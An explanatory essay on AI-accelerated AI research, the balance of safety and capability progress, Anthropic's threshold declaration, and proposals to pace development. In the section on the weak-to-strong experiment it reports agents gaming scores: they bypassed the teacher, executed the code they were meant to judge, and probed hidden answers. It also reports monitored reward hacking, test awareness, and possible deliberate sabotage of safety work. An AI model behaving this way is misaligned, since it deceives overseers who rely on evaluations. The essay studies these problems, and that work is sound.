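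The same is true of AI that speeds up AI research. Organisational habits limit that speedup too, as the trouble with code review shows, but an AI company has both the expertise and the incentive to change its habits quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously and plan to test for it regularly. They doubt that it is close because agents still do poorly at open-ended research, but that is a limit on capabilities, which a new model could change.

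### Which delays AI can shorten

The models that create new dangers can also help people respond to them. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws of all kinds. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Both did better than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to find a volunteer, convince them that the flaw was real and wait for them to have time to fix it.

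Amdahl's law applies to these delays too. Suppose a safeguard takes six months: two for engineering and four for testing, negotiation and installation. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the total falls to 4.2 months. But if capability progress has doubled in speed, those 4.2 months bring as much progress as 8.4 months did before, so the company is less protected than it was originally. If engineering took four of the six months instead, the total would fall to 2.4 months, which would bring only 4.8 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the company would be better protected than before.

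AI has not yet made designing tests much faster. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so AI may soon be able to help. METR would still need people to spend weeks attempting the longest tasks to find out how hard they are.

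Other delays are deliberate. The 90 days before a software flaw becomes public give developers time to fix it and users time to install the update. An AI system can draft a bill overnight, but hearings and votes still take months, which gives the people the bill affects a chance to object. Governments could shorten these periods in an emergency, but that would reduce the protection they provide.

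## Whether safety research speeds up as much

Fixed delays matter less if safety researchers already have an answer when a new danger appears, and AI can help them find one. Agents that write code and run experiments for a team making models more capable can do the same for a team trying to make models honest. Defenders of fast progress therefore argue that speed alone is harmless, because if safety research speeds up as much as capability progress, people will know as much about controlling each new model as they would have at the old pace.

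### The ratio of safety to capability progress

Suppose a company builds a new generation of models every year, and making each generation safe takes a year of safety research. If AI doubles the speed of both, a generation arrives every six months and researchers finish a year's worth of safety work in that time. The ratio of safety progress to capability progress stays at 1. If capability progress doubles but safety research speeds up by only 50%, the ratio falls to 0.75.

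| | Old pace | Both double | Capability doubles, safety rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between generations | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Safety work finished in that time, in months at the old pace | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Backlog of safety work after two years, in months at the old pace | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In the case shown in the last column, the company could truthfully say that its safety research was going faster than ever, even as that research fell a year behind.

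Speeding up safety research as much as capability research is enough only if the ratio between them was adequate to begin with and each generation of models needs the same amount of safety work. Models that can recognise when they are being tested probably need more. Faster safety research also would not shorten some delays, such as the months a legislature takes to pass a law.

Nobody knows how the speedup in safety research compares with the speedup in capability research. METR could measure capability progress at Anthropic because the company had an index of it, but there is no comparable index for safety. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data even on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, and they suggest that companies survey both. The best evidence so far comes from experiments on particular safety problems.

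### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's agents outperformed two researchers was on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. A weak model takes the human's place and labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. If the strong model only copies the labels, it will repeat the weak model's mistakes, so researchers want it to use what it has already learned to do better.

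Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score a training method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean the strong model reached 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean it reached 79.4%.

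The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, tested their own ideas, shared the findings on a forum, and reached 97% in five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

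The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They started with the researchers' code, and they worked about seven times as many hours if the two people kept to eight-hour days. They could also submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, so they were partly tuning their answers to the test. The agents weren't much cheaper, either. At $150 an hour, which Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, the two people's week would have cost about $16,800. The agents' main advantage is that a company can start hundreds more without hiring anyone. Wen and colleagues say they have many more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them.

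People chose the problem and the metric, and also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little less than three times the human result.

People also had to catch the agents cheating. In a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In a coding task, an agent ran the code it was supposed to judge. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries, but a company that looked only at the scores would have counted them as successes.

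The legitimate methods carried over unevenly to maths and coding. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so it is unknown how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple set-up partly explains the result, but they also say the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

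### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested the agents on more familiar problems. These were ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models for about half an hour at a time, and their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

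Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers worked on. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The treated models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and in five the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The study was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of this size.

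The result most relevant to a real company comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had the company's full safety training. The score came from an automated audit, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

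### Safety questions without a score

Both experiments gave the agents a number to raise, so they could try many ideas without needing much research taste. A company can also train its next model to do this kind of research better by using the number as a reward.

Much safety research fits this pattern. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the examples of jailbreak resistance and auditing games, in which researchers hide a flaw in a model for others to find. But researchers cannot measure today whether a safety technique will still work on a much smarter model, because that model does not exist yet.

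Other questions are conceptual, such as Lermen's questions about what it means for a system to be aligned and how it should behave under pressure when two people it answers to want different things. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing metrics as conceptual work too, though safety researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments. Agents can probably take over safety experiments at about the same time as capability experiments, because the skills are nearly the same. Conceptual work is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress.

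Even where a safety score exists, it is easier to fake than a capability score. A model can't pretend to have solved a hard maths problem if the checker is sound, but a model that would deceive its users can still behave well when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected awareness of the test in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more. An agent that raises a safety score might therefore be making the model better at spotting tests. In their work on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased this awareness, but how well that protects against the problem depends on how accurately they measured awareness.

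Lermen concludes that automation will speed up capability research, including research into dangerous capabilities, much more than alignment research. Dangerous skills often come with useful ones. Mythos, for example, is skilled at both attacking and defending computer systems. Dangerous skills can also spread by accident. In one experiment that Lermen cites, researchers trained open models on chemistry answers from a frontier model that had safeguards against dangerous requests. The open models still got better at dangerous chemistry.

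Lermen also points out a circularity. If automated safety research produces more than people can check, they will need AI overseers they can trust. But nobody yet knows how to build one, and learning how is one of the goals of safety research.

This evidence shows more about how hard safety research is to measure than about how much AI will speed it up. Capability research also has open-ended parts, and agents did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them two such questions. The difference in speedup depends on how much of each field's work can be scored. If 80% of capability work and 50% of safety work could be, and AI made that part ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law capability research would go 3.6 times faster overall and safety research 1.8 times faster. Nobody has measured the actual shares.

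### Why cheap labour may help safety more

Capability research also needs experiment compute, so an uplift of 3.6 speeds it up by much less than a factor of 3.6. Safety experiments are often much smaller. For example, the agents in the follow-up study tested each idea with half an hour of training on one chip. If safety research depends mostly on labour, the same uplift speeds it up more than it speeds up capability research.

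The next table extends the example to the pace of progress, accounting for experiment compute and for capability gains from bigger training runs. It uses Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour in capability research and assumes a weight of 0.8 for safety research. It also assumes that better methods supply half of capability growth.

| | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work with a checkable score | 80% | 50% |
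| Researcher uplift | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Weight of labour | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Speed-up of research | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Speed-up of progress | 1.5 | 1.6 |

On these assumptions, safety research just keeps up, even though AI helps safety researchers half as much as it helps capability researchers. If better methods supply 80% of the growth in capability instead of half, capability progress is 1.8 times as fast and safety falls behind. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent progress suggests that 80% may be closer to the truth.

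The weight of 0.8 is also high for some kinds of safety research. Small experiments take few resources, but their results may not hold for large models, as the trial on Sonnet 4 suggests. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Automated labour may therefore mostly speed up safety research that has little bearing on the strongest models.

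### Six per cent of research compute

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's published estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety. A hundred people running small experiments might hardly show up in the figure. The figure also covers only eight days, and a single large training run could have pushed it down. Some work is also hard to classify. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities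 activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for sorting such work but consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

The figure looks low beside the earlier promises and proposals collected in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But OpenAI's pledge was a fixed amount, not a share of future compute. If the company's compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year, as its research compute did from 2022 to 2025, 20% of the 2023 supply would be about 0.4% of the supply three years later.

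Because safety uses so little of the compute, a company could increase safety's share a great deal while slowing its other research only slightly. Doubling safety's share of Anthropic's compute from 6% to 12% would leave other research with 88% instead of 94%, a cut of about 6%. By Greenblatt's formula, 6% less experiment compute would slow software progress by about 3%. How much the extra compute would help safety depends on whether there is enough useful work for it. Companies could use it to run agents as well as experiments.

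### Spending early AI labour on safety

Some researchers want to use the first capable automated researchers mainly for safety work, before much stronger models arrive. OpenAI's 2023 plan, as Lermen describes it, was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and scale it up with vast amounts of compute. Wen and colleagues want agents to take over well-specified safety problems so that people can work on vaguer and riskier ones.

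The case for doing this early is that a safety method researchers discover this year can protect every later model, including those built during the most dangerous period. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. At full speed, the company spends 5% of its compute on safety, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly near the start, reduces the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability, though customers give up about two months' worth of service. However, the 75% is an assumption, and so is the idea that more safety compute reliably reduces the danger.

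That idea holds for automated research only if models become useful at safety work before they become too untrustworthy to do it. In the follow-up study, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agents had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but future models may not. A model could also try to preserve its faults by deliberately producing poor safety research that looked sound.

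People must also be able to check the results. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect later ideas to be harder to verify. If they are, the oversight gap would affect safety research too.

The company must also be willing to give safety teams the agents and chips, even though capability teams could use them to build better products. Cotton-Barratt argues that automating safety experiments needs no special push, since it will come with the automation of capability research. Efforts to automate conceptual work, such as building benchmarks and selecting training data for it, would help more. But agents are worst at this work, so for now the practical version of the proposal is to give them the experiments and move people to the questions that have no measurable score.

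If agents solved weak-to-strong supervision in a general way, Anthropic thinks it could use the same methods to train them on work that is hard to grade, such as planning a research project. This would help safety research a great deal, because it is held back in large part by the lack of good scores. But capability researchers could use the same methods to train AI to set research directions, which is the main part of their work that people still do.

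## Thresholds, waiting periods and slowdowns

If safety research cannot keep up with capability progress, the alternative is to slow capability progress, and somebody has to decide how fast is too fast. AI companies first tried to do this in their safety policies, which set thresholds, the levels of capability or rates of progress at which a company says it will take further precautions.

### From a replaced employee to a doubled pace

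Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The higher one required two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35², or more than a thousandfold, in one year.

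It is hard to test whether a model could replace a researcher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its task tests had become too easy for the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that five of them at first gave a worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or thought less of the model on reflection. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50% within three months, so the survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

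METR's more basic objection, from May 2026, was that full automation is the wrong thing to look for. AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis, and speed up progress massively, while people still chose the overall direction. A company in that position would stay below a threshold for full automation however fast its models improved.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy addresses this objection. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that there are now two ways to reach the threshold. The first is a model that can do the jobs of Anthropic's entire research staff, including engineers, at a similar cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as each of two baselines: the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, and the pace it would now expect without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for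 a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

The baseline excludes periods when AI helped much, so it does not rise as AI speeds up the company's progress. It may also make the new threshold easier to reach than the one from 2025. On dprkay's reading of Anthropic's capability index, effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year. Twice that pace is a hundredfold a year, whereas the old policy required a thousandfold, although the two measures of effective compute may not match.

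OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for both what AI can do and how fast it makes progress go.

| Policy | What AI can do | How fast progress goes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Twice the fastest earlier sustained pace, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Help as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | – |
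| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's "High" level comes closest to describing the automation of junior research, since it assumes that the AI is assisting a human researcher. Its "Critical" pace, which is five times as fast, is much further off. By Greenblatt's formula, reaching that pace would take an initial researcher uplift of about 26 if better methods supply 80% of the growth in capability, and about 54 if they supply half. Doubling the pace of capability progress would take an uplift of between 4.4 and 7.4. Google DeepMind gives no number for its threshold, so it can decide case by case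 what counts as substantial, and outsiders cannot easily show that it has crossed the line.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

By the summer, tests of individual models could no longer settle the question. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's limit. Based partly on what Anthropic had told it, METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its August risk report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on that report, Anthropic was noticeably less confident this time because models had become too capable for its best tests.

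That left the pace of progress, for which the private figure of 1.97 was just short of a doubling. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the pace. A company can use a threshold to decide when to act, but nobody could use this one to judge whether the danger had changed.

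Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the risks of its business in filings with the US securities regulator. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It also wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became possible, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*.

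METR published its measurement of a doubled pace on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. A day later it wrote that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

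Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements arrive late. A benchmark score shows how good the research was some months ago, and by the time several scores form a trend, staff may already be using a stronger model. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

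Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from both employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better testing of its safeguards. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. OpenAI's 2025 policy was stricter on paper, since it called for halting development at the "Critical" level until the company had adequate safeguards. But OpenAI set that level so high that its pace of development could more than double without triggering the halt.

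### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked only for preparation, which is easier to support than a slowdown itself. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay on the debate that followed, describes how the Hugging Face hack alarmed many more people, because OpenAI had trained models for months without noticing that they shared a message board.

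In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that companies had to slow capability progress so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Goertzel did not expect much to come of Amodei's call to slow down.

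The October filing gave sceptics some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also reads it to mean that Anthropic has built its business plan on recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") and warns that without it the company would lose to its rivals. A company with that plan has a strong reason to want the speed-up, even though its chief executive calls it dangerous.

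A month later, Anthropic nevertheless slowed part of its own work. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, and government power to block dangerous training, internal use and releases.

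### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The number is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Researchers keep finding compute multipliers, which they can apply when the delayed model's training begins. Chips set aside for pretraining can run experiments instead. A company can also keep improving its models after pretraining, as Anthropic did with three successive Claude Sonnet models.

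The company does lose six weeks of help from the new model, but this may set its research back by only a few days. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, 42 days without it means losing 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half, days of research. If it would make research 30% faster, the loss rises to nearly 13 days, so the first estimate would be too low if the new model were a large improvement. If all research had stopped instead, the company would have lost the full six weeks.

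Anthropic may have slowed itself more by moving researchers than by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that the company is transferring a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If a tenth of its capabilities researchers moved, software progress would be about 3% slower under Greenblatt's formula with a λ of 0.5, a loss of more than ten days over a year. The move would also speed up safety research, which a delay in pretraining does not do by itself.

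But delaying the capability timeline is only one way the six weeks could help. Amodei says their main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If thieves would have stolen the weights in December and better security stops them in January, the delay has helped even if the model is just as capable as it would have been. The benefit depends on how much security and alignment work gets done in the six weeks, which the modelling leaves out.

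### What a waiting period does

A waiting period targets the feedback loop directly. The company can build a new model as fast as before, but its researchers can't use it in their research for a time. Lifland estimates how much two such waiting periods would delay two milestones.

| Wait before each new model can help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
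|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of the wait, and the second by nearly twice as much, because late help with one model also delays the next one. A 14-day wait, if the company maintained it, would therefore achieve several times as much as the single six-week delay in pretraining.

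A fixed waiting period also has more effect as progress speeds up, unlike safeguards that take a fixed time to build, which become less effective. Suppose a company has to wait 60 days before its researchers can use each new model. If it finishes a better model every 120 days, the researchers work with an outdated one half the time. If it finishes one every 60 days, they are always one model behind, and at one every 30 days they are always two behind.

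The wait also gives testers time. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a 14-day wait would barely cover one kind of test and leave no time to deal with the results. Sixty to 90 days would allow repeated tests and some repairs. Because the restriction covers only capabilities research, safety teams could use the new model from the first day. That would give safety research a head start on each generation, but only if the company could tell the two kinds of research apart.

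The legal version would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would cover every small improvement from January 2027, so a weaker rule would cause less delay. An agency could close the loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the full waiting period, but it would then have to measure capability often and accurately, which is getting harder.

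### Bans, caps and minimum precautions

Some legislators want to ban the dangerous kind of research rather than slow it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

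A narrower ban would still need to define self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, which companies have relied on for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A ban on the far end would still let companies automate junior research, because people still choose the problems and approve the results. A company could double or triple its pace without breaking such a law. A ban that covered more of the spectrum would have to specify how much AI help is allowed, and would soon resemble a limit on the speed of research.

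Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Regulators would then not have to judge how dangerous a model was, which nobody can yet do reliably. But the cap would have to be severe. By Greenblatt's formula, halving experiment compute slows software progress by about 27%, and offsetting a doubling in the speed of progress would take a cut of nearly 80%. The real effect would be larger, because a cut would also leave fewer chips for running AI researchers, which the formula doesn't count. Companies would have a reason to describe capability experiments as something else.

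Other proposals aim to make fast research less dangerous without setting a speed limit. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four precautions for companies whose AI agents significantly speed up development. Companies should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. They should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. They should quickly tell their government about any catastrophic risk that emerges, and protect their software from theft by people or AI. Only the first precaution would necessarily limit the pace of research, because there is a limit to how quickly people can understand the details. Disclosure and better security would be useful even if AI had sped up research very little, so they are easier to justify when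 the evidence of a speed-up is weak.

Any of these rules would work better with signs of acceleration that appear earlier than benchmark scores do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert controls. A change in how researchers spend their time can show up before the models they are building are finished. None of these figures would prove that the pace of progress had doubled, but a sharp change could trigger an outside investigation, which requires less certainty than a ban.

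### The objections to slowing down

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's figure of two or three days, because customers may wait six weeks for the product even if the research loses much less time. Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), although a single morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

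A law that made all US companies wait would solve this problem among them, but not between the United States and China. Amodei estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about a third of a 12-month lead or most of a 6-month one. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

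Lifland thinks reasonable precautions would take many years, far longer than any lead the US has. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, it would have the US resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree because they differ on how hard the safety problem is. A domestic speed limit may be enough if a few extra months of work can make the risks very small, but if the work takes a decade, a 90-day waiting period hardly matters without a deal with China.

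Another objection is that leading companies want rules their competitors cannot afford. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Audits and risk assessments do burden a small company more than Anthropic, though a law can exempt small developers. A waiting period mostly restrains the company with the strongest model, which helps its competitors. Amodei also opposes two things that a company seeking protection would probably want. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would let states pass stricter rules in most areas and would not shield companies that follow the federal rules from lawsuits.

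Anthropic's interests may still shape what it asks for. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries were not enough to delay the sale of shares. This is a good reason to let someone else set the length of a waiting period, but not to reject the idea because Anthropic suggested it.

Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slowdown delays a cure by two months, people will die whom it would have saved. The cure may be delayed by less time than the slowdown lasts, because clinical trials take years and researchers can keep using existing models to prepare them. A waiting period like Anthropic's would not stop a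 hospital or drug company from using a new model, since it restricts only research on making AI more capable. A long general pause would harm patients much more, and its supporters have to argue that the danger it prevents is worse.

Even a good rule may be impossible to enforce, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not which models its researchers use internally. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Access alone is not enough, though, since METR had plenty of it and still could not publish most of its best evidence. Karpf points out that bank inspectors have influence because the government can punish banks that ignore them, whereas evaluators invited by a company have no such backing.

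The US government would probably need a new law to provide that power. A reader argues in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that no existing statute mentions training runs or limits on capability. The president's emergency economic powers look like a weak substitute because the Supreme Court ruled that they do not authorise peacetime tariffs. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but the president, whose adviser has dismissed the plan, would still have to sign a bill. Until a law passes, Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time.
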